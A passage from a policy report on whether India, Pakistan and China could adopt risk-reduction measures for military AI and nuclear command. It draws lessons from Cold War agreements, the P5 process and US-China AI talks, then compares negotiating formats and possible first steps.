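| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, with a line for each pair | Only if duty officers can speak at once; a written exchange between leaders is too slow | Useful for reporting a fault, but the other side cannot check the report |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Yes; the duties are the same for any number | Helps before a launch and afterwards, rarely during one | Partly; it covers false warnings and interference, if a government admits them |
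| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Better in pairs, and at sea rather than on disputed land | Yes, because it prevents clashes before missiles fly | Yes for how drones and ships behave; no for how their software works |
| Preventing nuclear war, 1973 | Yes, as a declaration | No | No; it gives nobody anything to observe |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Yes, though each state would limit what the others see | Good for routine notices, too slow for most alarms | Can carry questions and explanations, but not prove them |
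| Launch notifications, 1988 | Yes; one notice can go to both neighbours | Yes, because notice comes a day before launch | Helps warning software to recognise a test, without revealing the software |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | Difficult where the parties dispute the border | Yes for stray aircraft and drones, if both sides monitor the agreed frequency | Partly; it bars harmful interference with command networks, but the culprit may be unknown |
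| Joint warning centre, agreed 1998–2000 | Very difficult; the data would reveal what each state's sensors can detect | Only with automatic data links and staff on duty | Yes in principle, because independent data can expose a false alarm |

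## What do the P5 process and the US-China talks on AI show?

China took no part in the US-Soviet agreements, but it has joined two later sets of talks that give more evidence of how it might deal with India. In the P5 process, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT discuss nuclear policy among themselves. In the other, Chinese and American officials have discussed the dangers of AI, once in 2024 and again from September 2026.

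### The P5 process

The United Kingdom started the P5 process in September 2009 by inviting China, France, Russia and the United States to a conference in London. Members of the NPT were due to review the treaty the next year, and the five wanted to show some progress on their promise to pursue disarmament. They have met in most years since, and the chair rotates roughly once a year. The process has no secretariat and cannot bind its members.

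China led the P5's work on a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms in several languages, which the five published for the 2015 review conference. Translation can cause misunderstandings in this field. The usual Chinese word for "deterrence", for example, also suggests coercion, so a Chinese official may hear a threat where an American meant a defensive policy. But the five took many definitions from documents they had agreed on elsewhere, and critics complained that the glossary avoided the most disputed ideas.

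The five also brief one another on doctrine, meaning why each has nuclear weapons and when it might use them. The briefings largely repeat published policy, but officials can ask questions about it. These exchanges depend on the political climate. After a conference in Washington in 2016, the five did not hold another until China hosted one in Beijing in January 2019.

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the P5 affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used in 1985. They added that they did not target their weapons at one another or at any other state. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Within days Vladimir Putin raised the alert status of Russia's nuclear forces, and nothing in the statement required him to consult the other four leaders first.

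The process continued after the invasion, but mostly as meetings of lower-ranking officials. In August 2022 Russia blocked the final document of the NPT review conference over passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. Russia took the chair of the P5 process in 2023, followed by China in August 2024 and the United Kingdom in 2025. In December 2024, China gathered experts in Dubai to discuss doctrine. Any agreement on AI at the next review conference, in New York in spring 2026, would apply only to members of the treaty, which India and Pakistan have not joined.

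In November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration without the other two P5 leaders. They repeated the sentence about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) point out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that it also gives no date for the dialogue. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told them that the reaffirmation was positive but that "we need much more than rhetoric". It is hard to tell whether the sentence has made any leader more careful.

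### A promise that two of the five did not make

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint commitment on AI and nuclear weapons in a working paper for the 2022 review conference. They promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on the use of nuclear weapons. The promise covers the analysis of warning data as well as the decision itself.

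Neither Russia nor China joined the United States, Britain and France in this promise, and neither has explained why in any detail. Part of the reason is probably that the three are NATO allies who wrote the text themselves and jointly condemned Russia's nuclear rhetoric at the same conference. Their paper also favoured openness about doctrine and forces, which China resists. China may have been wary of a promise that covered early warning, since it is building a new warning system whose software it does not discuss.

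In May 2024 a US State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited both countries to make a similar promise. That November, China agreed to a narrower promise with only the United States.

The following year, when the General Assembly debated resolution 80/23, Russia argued that the recognised nuclear powers should discuss AI in NC3 among themselves before the Assembly did. This order has some merit, because the five understand their own command systems and are unlikely to describe them candidly in front of nearly 190 other governments. But Russia had recently chaired the P5 process for a year, and no joint text on AI resulted. India and Pakistan would also have had to wait for the results of a discussion they could not attend.

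By the summer of 2026, the P5 states had apparently made no joint promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was then still urging China and the United States to persuade the other three to accept this principle. His essay appears in the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

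### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the conversation drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. The two governments did not hold a second round.

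The leaders nevertheless reached their statement on human control over nuclear use in Lima that November. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the one-sentence statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy".

MacCarthy and Schonander explain that the two governments could agree because each already thought it wise to keep AI out of the decision. Neither made its promise conditional on the other's, and they negotiated only when and where to announce their promises. A parallel declaration needs no inspectors and little trust. But if one government later changed its policy, the other might never find out, and could not accuse it of breaking a treaty.

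### The gap, and the talks of 2026

The United States and China held no official talks on AI for 28 months after Geneva. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, where China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but CNAS found that nothing had followed by May 2026. Sun is more positive about the meeting because both sides said they would continue working together on AI. He takes this as a sign that interest in such talks continues even when the party in power in Washington changes.

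MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic allowed a group to use the model for defence, but the group included no Chinese institutions, and the company's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. China now had a practical reason to talk, and so did the United States, which feared that criminals or terrorists would obtain such a model.

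Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. By July, officials were planning the talks for September, shortly before Xi was due to visit Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

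On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Chinese officials described the first round of the AI dialogue as part of the regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

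The two governments have described each step differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on "protocols" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI, with no details of its scope |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel; the expected agenda includes checks before release and human authority over important decisions | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and an incident channel; no list of topics |
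| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | A call by Xi for coordination on safety, with AI always under human control; no mention of a military agreement |

The US and China have not even settled what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China went on calling it AI. The difference may be harmless, but a government that has to decide quickly whether an event belongs on the "SI incident" channel needs to know what SI includes.

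Before the November meeting, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. The channel also seems designed for faults in a country's advanced models, which might not include a radar program at an air-defence battery.

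The September summit also produced a separate promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Military communications may matter more than the AI channel in a crisis between armed forces, because officers already know whom to call about a collision or a stray missile.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

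Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI. This would go far beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear use. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also gave a narrower version in the same interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

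Those are very different promises. Suppose a commander orders a raid by 50 drones, each of which chooses its own target. That order is enough to keep the narrower promise, but the wider one would require a person to be involved each time a drone selected a target.

It is also uncertain whether China thinks it made either promise. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but did not mention weapons. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the agreed sentence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work. At the same gathering Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle AI (EconoTimes'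 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), so his administration may not want to turn Bessent's sentence into detailed rules. For now it is safest to treat the 2024 statement as the only commitment on military AI that both countries have clearly made.

The two governments had also promised another round of their AI dialogue for November. They had not announced a separate date for it two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention a round taking place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

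### What the unofficial experts did

Academics and retired officials held talks while serving officials did not. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and security since October 2019 and, according to Xiao and colleagues, have published three reports on terminology. This work is slow, but it lets each side find out, before a minister has to sign anything, that the other understands a phrase such as "human control" differently. No public document shows that these talks produced the Lima statement, but they did give both governments people who had already discussed the subject with the other side.

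In his essay, Sun suggests what such groups can do next. He thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that the two countries should look for limits both could accept. He proposes dividing nuclear systems and imagined conflicts into stages, from deployment to decision, and asking what could go wrong at each. His Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian recommends parallel exercises in which each side practises its response to an AI accident. She fears a government might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

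In September 2026, experts from the two countries published more specific proposals from Track 2 talks. The News International reports that a Fudan University scholar named Jiang wants both governments to prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack a nuclear command system. He would also protect energy, finance and health care from such attacks. His second idea is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to an intrusion, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

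Jiang also wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen agreement, two months later, illustrate this problem. The governments partly met Jiang's hotline request within about a week, though the channel they announced was not military.

Specialists disagree about whether military AI is a sensible place to begin. CNAS calls it the most tractable part of the subject, because the United States and China both want to avoid an accidental war, whereas their companies compete for the same customers. It proposes that officials work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice and extend the talks to conventional arms, covering incidents such as a collision between the two countries' drone ships. Sun thinks the governments should build on the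 principles they share and not rush into detailed military talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with technical exchanges on testing AI models and exclude anything resembling arms control.

The record so far supports the cautious view. In 2026 the governments created a dialogue and a channel for incidents involving AI models, but on military AI they have produced only a single sentence, which one of them has described. CNAS could reply that the governments have hardly tried, but it concedes that Beijing has a poor record of keeping earlier promises, such as a 2015 agreement on cyber security.

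At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed "selective sharing". Each side would begin by discussing a few incidents, perhaps using only public information, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong model at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. Both remarks appear in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

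### What could carry over to Asia

A joint glossary would suit India, Pakistan and China quite well. India abstained on resolution 80/23 partly because states did not agree on what the main concepts meant, and a glossary would directly address that complaint. It would not require anyone to reveal where a radar is or how well its software performs. China has already led such a project among the P5 and taken part in another with Americans. A three-way glossary should start with the contested terms, though. If it defined "algorithm" and "satellite" but left out "human control", it would repeat the weakness of the P5 glossary.

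Defining terms could also become a way to put off commitments. The five nuclear powers spent years on their glossary and still have no joint commitment on AI. India, China and Pakistan could avoid this by defining only the few terms they need for one specific statement.

Short political statements would be even easier to agree on. The Lima formula suits rivals who do not trust each other, because each government describes its own policy without bargaining over the other's. India and China have already made almost the same promise separately. They could repeat it on the same day without recognising anything about each other's legal status. Such a statement would do little by itself to prevent a false alarm, but officials could cite it when asking for a meeting on how to keep the promise.

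Chan's selective sharing could be easier in South Asia than between the United States and China, because India and Pakistan have a well-documented accident to discuss, the BrahMos launch of 2022. Indian court filings and Pakistani military briefings already describe it in some detail. Experts could ask how each side's warning software would have classified the missile, without either government disclosing anything new.

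Unofficial preparation also helped to bridge the gap between Geneva and the talks of 2026, although it could not restart official talks. Chan stresses that the official dialogue matters because it needs a "green light from the top" in Beijing. Indian and Pakistani experts might prepare an excellent paper with Chinese colleagues and find that no Chinese official had permission to receive it. It would therefore help if serving officials from all three countries attended some unofficial meetings in a private capacity.

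A more practical lesson from the Geneva meeting is that governments should agree beforehand what sort of people to send. If India sent engineers who work on radar software and China sent diplomats who handle the border, the talks would probably turn to the border.

### What would not carry over

The P5 process is open only to the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and China values it partly for that reason. The same restriction appears in unofficial Chinese proposals. When Sun lists the nuclear powers that should join China and the United States in promising human control, he names Britain, France and Russia but not India or Pakistan, although both are China's neighbours and a false alarm between them could easily affect China. He does suggest taking the principle to the United Nations, where India and Pakistan would at least have a vote.

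Neither set of talks has helped to manage a crisis. The P5 process has no duty officers or telephone line. The US-China incident channel is so new that nobody outside the two governments can say whether it works. China's earlier record on crisis calls with Washington is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani militaries is already a better crisis tool than anything either set of talks has produced.

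The US-China talks also depend heavily on meetings between presidents. Biden and Xi had to meet before officials could gather in Geneva, and they announced the Lima statement at another summit. Trump and Xi took each of the 2026 steps when they met in person. Summits give officials a deadline and some authority, but little happens between them. Leaders can also use summits to announce statements before anyone has worked out the details, as seems to have happened in Shenzhen.

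India and China could perhaps work through summits in this way, since Modi and Xi have resumed meeting. India and Pakistan could not, because their prime ministers do not hold summits, and another militant attack would probably lead them to cancel any they planned. A process that includes Pakistan would have to rely on military officers or civil servants who keep meeting even when their leaders do not.

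The motives differ as well. China and the United States resumed talks because a new AI model alarmed both and neither wants such models to reach terrorists. India and Pakistan also worry about armed groups with better technology, but each accuses the other of supporting those groups. If militants were involved in an AI incident, the two governments would argue over who was responsible before they discussed the software.

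### How China might treat India

China's conduct in these talks suggests that it would accept general principles more readily than duties to disclose. It led work on the glossary, endorsed the sentence on nuclear war and agreed to human control in its narrowest form. It did not join the three Western powers' wider promise, and its public accounts of the 2026 talks are less specific than the American ones. India should therefore expect a Chinese draft to be short and general, with little about early-warning systems.

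China also prefers to set the terms itself. In July 2024, shortly before it took the P5 chair, it proposed that the recognised nuclear powers sign a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The proposal left out India, the only nuclear-armed state besides China with a standing no-first-use pledge. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University whose views aisafetychina summarises, writes that China would not accept AI rules "defined unilaterally by the US", and an Indian negotiator would raise much the same objection to rules defined by China.

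Renshaw and Hunnicutt note that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with Washington on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller. India's arsenal is much smaller than China's, so India could use the same argument to ask China to go first. China further weakened its argument in the Shenzhen declaration by promising to discuss nuclear risks with two countries whose arsenals are far larger than its own. If that dialogue takes place, China will also find it harder to object to three-way nuclear talks in principle, and would have to say openly that it objects to India's status.

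The same declaration commits China to work against nuclear proliferation, and Indian officials may suspect that this is directed at India. China has used the NPT against India before, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

China would probably not treat talks with India as urgent. Its interest in the American talks grew when an American company built a model that China lacked and could not obtain. India has no comparable model, and China considers it a lesser military threat than the United States. China might still agree to talk in order to keep the border calm, or to show other developing countries that it takes AI safety seriously, but India would have little leverage if China lost interest. A visit by the Dalai Lama to a disputed border district, or a new Indian arms deal with the United States, could lead China to halt the talks, as it halted nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over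 arms sales to Taiwan.

Some evidence points the other way. China refused the American defence secretary's call in 2023, but its local commanders met Indian officers within days of the deadly fight at Galwan, and Chinese border guards helped India to find a lost drone in 2017. Those contacts were between officers on the spot with a narrow problem to solve, and did not involve India's nuclear status. Indian diplomats could also use Cai's argument that AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club of a few technological powers, since China itself counts India as part of the Global South.

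## Should the talks have three parties, two, four or more?

India and Pakistan arranged their May 2025 ceasefire over a hotline between their armies. But the fears that lead them to arm involve at least four countries, because India also arms against China, and China against the United States. Analysts who want talks on military AI therefore disagree about how many governments to invite. Two governments can act faster and keep secrets more easily, but a larger group is more likely to include the country whose forces caused a participant's fears.

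### Two at a time

Topychkanov concluded in 2021 that two-way talks were more feasible than three-way ones. Neither China nor Pakistan thinks their relationship with each other has a nuclear dimension, so they have little reason to negotiate with each other in three-way talks. He made a partial exception for emerging technologies and autonomous systems, which he thought might need a wider format. One likely reason is that private companies develop much of this technology, as an American expert pointed out at the SIPRI workshops, so two neighbouring governments could not control it by themselves.

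Saalman and Topychkanov sorted 28 proposals from those workshops by how viable they looked. They put nuclear dialogue between China and India in the top group, because unofficial versions had already taken place. Dialogue among China, India and Pakistan went into the middle group.

Any two-way talks would leave out an important party. India cannot discuss limits with Pakistan without thinking of China, and China worries that India would pass on what it heard to the United States, Japan and Australia. This is a serious objection to two-way talks on sharing data or limiting weapons. It matters much less for talks on handling a false alarm on the Line of Control, where only the Indian and Pakistani armies need to talk.

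India and China may also find it easier to discuss AI without Pakistan. At a New Delhi summit in September 2026, China proposed cooperation on open-source AI within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India but not Pakistan. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, asks whether AI could be one of the first new fields to test the improvement in relations between the two countries. The Chinese analysts Deng interviewed saw shared interests but wanted more political trust first. They were discussing civilian uses, so an agreement would do little to bring about talks on air-defence software.

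### All three together

Feroz Hassan Khan's *Trilateral Strategic Confidence Building Measures in Southern Asia* (2021) makes the fullest case for three-way talks. India has always rejected Pakistan's Strategic Restraint Regime partly because it ignores China, so Khan would include China. He also proposes that the three countries' military chiefs set up joint working groups of senior officers and civilians. Their agenda would include AI, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces.

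China usually objects that such talks would recognise India and Pakistan as nuclear-weapon states. Khan replies that a discussion "would not confer status" on either. He cannot control how other governments would interpret it, but Chinese and American ambassadors met for years before the United States recognised the People's Republic, which suggests that he is right.

Khan himself doubts that three-way talks will happen soon. He thinks his plan would work only if all three governments first decided to cooperate, probably with help from other major powers. He suggests that India first hold separate talks with China and with Pakistan, and that the three governments merge the results later. This order is sensible, but the merger would have to wait for the slower pair, currently India and Pakistan, which have no formal dialogue.

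The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a group of political, military and diplomatic figures from across the region, began a project on the three countries with the Toda Peace Institute in 2021, partly to see whether all three could join a single restraint regime. According to the Toda Peace Institute, the experts never agreed on whether the countries form a triangle, part of a longer chain or two separate rivalries. The answer affects who should attend the talks. If there are only two separate rivalries, China and Pakistan have nothing to negotiate with each other, and a three-way meeting would consist of separate negotiations between India and China and between India and Pakistan.

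China accepts three-way meetings in principle. It held its sixth dialogue with Pakistan and Afghanistan in Kabul in 2025 (Mehta and Bhole, 2025, *China's Trilateral Diplomacy and the Reshaping of South Asia's Regional Order*). It has also agreed to talks with Russia and the United States about nuclear risk, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Those talks follow from the Shenzhen summit, which Sunny K S (2026) calls the first meeting of the three presidents in *Trump, Putin and Xi Control 11,000 Nuclear Warheads*. India did not take part in the summit, although China's build-up worries it. Hasnain (2026), a retired Indian general, argues in *Making Shenzhen and Quad pledges work for the world* that the summit's declarations still need a mechanism and timelines.

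A better reason for China to stay out of talks with India and Pakistan is that it would have to take sides. Zhang Jiegen, who directs the Pakistan Study Center at Fudan University, writes in a column for the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *China-India Brief #263* (2026) that any visible tilt by China towards one neighbour would provoke a sharp response from the other. But he also calls the three countries a "durable strategic triangle" and hopes they will return to dialogue and crisis management. Most of the Chinese experts at the SIPRI workshops had denied that China affected nuclear relations in South Asia, so Zhang's column suggests that Chinese opinion is less uniform than it seemed in 2021.

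### Adding the United States

*The Strategic Chain*, a Brookings report (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017), explains why talks among four countries might achieve more than talks among three. Restraint by India and Pakistan may first require restraint by the United States and China. Three-way talks would seek restraint from China without including the United States, the country China arms against.

American participation would also give India support on some questions, instead of leaving it to face China and Pakistan alone. For example, the Brookings participants found that India and the United States consider missile defence potentially stabilising, while China and Pakistan consider it destabilising. Saalman and Topychkanov recommend adding the United States, Russia or both to any three-way talks because China does not want to be caught between India and Pakistan.

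If the United States joined, it and China might spend the talks on their own disputes, as they did at their 2024 talks on AI in Geneva. Einhorn and Sidhu left Russia out of their project partly to keep US-Russian disputes from complicating it, and US-Chinese disputes could complicate these talks in the same way. Their participants nevertheless found the American and Chinese exchanges on crisis stability instructive for India and Pakistan.

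Whether the United States needs to attend depends on the subject. India and Pakistan can discuss without it a radar program that mistakes airliners for missiles. Talks on software that finds mobile missiles would probably need the United States, because China is unlikely to limit its own software while the United States improves the equivalent.

### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

Khan thinks the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) would be the best place to begin. China, India, Pakistan and Russia are all members, so nobody would have to decide whom to invite, and membership doesn't depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One Chinese nuclear expert at the SIPRI workshops also suggested the SCO for nuclear discussions, along with the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore.

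Indian and Chinese ministers used SCO gatherings in Moscow to meet during the 2020 border crisis, and the foreign ministers agreed on five points for easing tension. Even so, the last two places on the border took until October 2024 to settle. Some Russian experts credit Russia, as host, more than the SCO.

Pakistan's presence makes the SCO harder for India to use. Decisions need consensus, and in June 2025 India refused to sign a joint statement by the defence ministers because it did not mention the Pahalgam attack. The members' leaders condemned the attack in a declaration that September, so such a dispute need not block agreement for long, but a working group on AI would probably have stopped meeting in between. The SCO also excludes the United States, which makes it a poor place to ask China to accept limits.

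### Geneva and New York

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, includes all nine nuclear-armed countries. China, India and Pakistan sit there without having to settle who counts as a nuclear-weapon state. But the Conference works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Pakistan has blocked negotiations there on a ban on making material for nuclear weapons, and a proposal on AI could easily be blocked too.

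The United Nations discussions on military AI are more promising because all three governments appear to have supported them. Saalman and Topychkanov's top group includes multilateral consultations on how AI and autonomous weapons affect nuclear risk. They noted that the existing talks on autonomous weapons would have to broaden their narrow scope. But India and Pakistan would have little chance to discuss their own border in such a large forum.

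Sood makes the modest suggestion that diplomats from the three countries, who already attend the same meetings on autonomous weapons and space debris, regularly meet separately on the margins. The Toda Peace Institute's experts made a similar proposal for official three-way meetings. No government would have to host the others, and the subject would be technology rather than any country's nuclear status.

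The diplomats who attend such meetings mostly deal with the laws of war and cannot speak for a nuclear command. They could still compare definitions and report back to the officials who can. Governments would also not need to announce a small meeting, so they could resume it after a crisis without defending a new peace process at home.

### The five recognised powers plus two

Saalman and Topychkanov also put a seven-country forum, made up of the P5 plus India and Pakistan, in their top group. The Brookings participants had recommended an official or unofficial dialogue among the same seven countries on stability, confidence-building and arms control. It would include the United States and Russia, and China would not have to manage India and Pakistan alone.

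Saalman and Topychkanov surprisingly rank this format above three-way talks, even though it would make the recognition problem worse. India would sit beside the P5 as an equal, which is close to what China has refused for years. They propose a new platform instead of an enlarged P5 process, but other members of the treaty would still notice which states were taking part. Their ranking also relied on interest among unofficial experts in 2021.

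Agreement among the recognised powers has since become harder. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. The centre still thinks there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear matters than on other AI or nuclear questions. Its new project looks first at what China and the United States might accept, and then at the views of other nuclear powers. Starting with those two is probably the faster route to a text, but India and Pakistan might later face pressure to adopt wording they did not help draft.

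### Statements without a meeting

Governments can also make matching statements separately, as China and India have in effect done on human control over nuclear use. Pakistan could do the same without an invitation. Sood suggests a similar approach to incidents at sea, using parallel bilateral agreements.

Each government could also examine its own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, promotes "fail-safe reviews", in which a state checks its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. According to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), American and Pakistani experts and officials discussed these reviews at their second workshop, held online on 20 and 21 May 2026, including how to adapt them to two very different command systems. China and India could carry out such reviews without telling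 Pakistan what they found.

The drawback is that no one can ask questions. If Pakistan promised human control, India would not learn whether the promise covered a unit authorized to launch early in a crisis. A published statement still gives diplomats something specific to ask about when they next meet.

### What the unofficial meetings achieved

The Brookings group met in Beijing in March 2016, in Doha that May and in Washington in October. Its members were unusually senior. Khalid Kidwai had run the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons for 15 years and was advising the National Command Authority. Ajit Bhavnani had headed India's Strategic Forces Command in its early years, and Sha Zukang had founded the arms control department of China's foreign ministry.

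By consensus, the group recommended 17 measures for the four countries to consider, some of them open to other states. One was a dialogue on how new technology affects strategic stability. Another was that governments consider not launching cyber attacks on nuclear command and control. The participants spoke only for themselves, and the four governments have not jointly and publicly adopted any of the measures.

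The APLN and Toda project held its first workshop online on 18 and 21 February 2022. The participants included a former military adviser to the Indian government, a former Pakistani foreign secretary and two scholars based in China. Topychkanov had warned the year before that some senior people avoid online meetings for fear of leaks, and that not every country allows the same video software.

The project's experts met in person in Kathmandu from 23 to 25 November 2022. APLN's *Managing Strategic Risks in Asia and the Pacific* reports that 26 people from the three countries and six other countries attended. They thought that emerging technology offered a "window of opportunity" for the three to talk. One example they gave was a promise by India and Pakistan not to attack each other through cyberspace. They supported several formats. They wanted India and Pakistan to resume dialogue at the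 highest level, and India and China to add nuclear weapons to their existing talks. They also suggested naval talks among all three, and a P5 dialogue expanded to include the other nuclear-armed states.

The participants also called for "Asia-led, Asia-based, and Asia-funded" solutions. The Brookings project, by contrast, had relied on American money, some of it from a US Navy college. The APLN and Toda project later published nine papers, according to APLN's *India-Pakistan-China Nuclear Dynamics*. No government has publicly taken up its proposals, and there is no public record of a comparable three-way meeting in 2025 or 2026.

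Unofficial contact between India and Pakistan has been more active. ThePrint's *India-Pakistan held 3 rounds of Track II talks after Op Sindoor* (2026) reports at least three rounds since May 2025. Retired officers discussed how to prevent escalation in December 2025, and former diplomats and officers met in Doha for two days in February 2026. People involved told ThePrint that the Pakistani army now has more formal control over who attends and what they say, and that some Indian delegations brief senior security officials afterwards. Such meetings may produce fewer original ideas, but those ideas reach both governments.

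Another meeting in Colombo included a former Indian army chief, a senior figure from the ideological parent organisation of India's ruling party, and Pakistani officials. The Indian government says it neither takes part in such meetings nor supports them. Kashmir Times' *India–Pakistan Track II must also include Afghanistan and China* argues for turning them into a formal four-way process, with China providing logistics and advice instead of mediating. The Indian government would probably see little difference between advising and mediating. The participants have recently made the talks workable by setting aside Kashmir and water to concentrate on preventing escalation, and adding more countries could undo that focus.

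Unofficial talks between the United States and China also help to inform official discussions, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The three-way meetings have had well-connected participants but no official talks to inform. A new series would be more useful if each government at least agreed beforehand to receive a report.

### The formats compared

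In the table, "accepted" means that a government has agreed to use the format, even if only for a related subject.

| Format | Includes the states whose forces cause the fear? | Avoids the recognition problem? | Can work in a crisis? | Has any government accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Yes for Pakistan; leaves out China, which India fears | Yes | Yes, through the military hotline | Both, but no official nuclear talks since 2012 |
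| India and China | Yes for India; leaves out the United States, which China fears | Only if both agree that talks do not affect India's status | Partly, through border commanders | Both for the border, neither for a formal nuclear dialogue |
| China, India and Pakistan | All but the United States | No, unless they make a similar reservation | Not without new links | None for nuclear risk |
| The three and the United States | Yes | No | Not as a group, though US diplomats have helped in past crises | None |
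| SCO | All but the United States | Mostly, until nuclear weapons are on the agenda | Only as a place to meet | All three are members; none has agreed to nuclear talks there |
| Conference on Disarmament | Yes | Yes | No | All three attend, but it is deadlocked |
| UN talks on military AI, with three-way meetings on the margins | Yes in the main talks; the margins leave out the United States | Yes, if the subject is technology | No | All three appear to have backed the main talks; none has agreed to the margins |
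| P5 with India and Pakistan | Yes | No; this is where the problem is worst | No | None |
| Parallel statements | Any state that chooses to make one | Yes | No | China and India have made similar ones |

In major crises, India and Pakistan have used their military hotline, and India and China have used talks between their border commanders. It therefore makes sense to send urgent warnings through these two-country channels, even if a larger group writes the general rules. For example, India and China should be able to exchange messages about a stray drone in Ladakh without going through Pakistan.

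A meeting on the sidelines of other meetings in Geneva would require the fewest concessions from each government for a first conversation among all three. China would not have to recognise India's nuclear status, India would not have to reopen talks on Kashmir, and Pakistan could raise its worries about Indian surveillance software with China present. None of the three has agreed to such a meeting, and India could still keep its diplomat away after another attack like the one at Pahalgam.

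## Which measures on military AI could they adopt first, and could they be checked?

The easiest useful step would be for India and Pakistan to agree that their army hotline also covers stray drones and software errors, and for India and China to agree the same about contacts between their border commanders. Neither pair would need a new forum or have to settle any country's nuclear status. Analysts have proposed other measures, from a statement on human control to permanent risk-reduction centres. Most would be easy to adopt, but few would let a country check whether its neighbour was complying.

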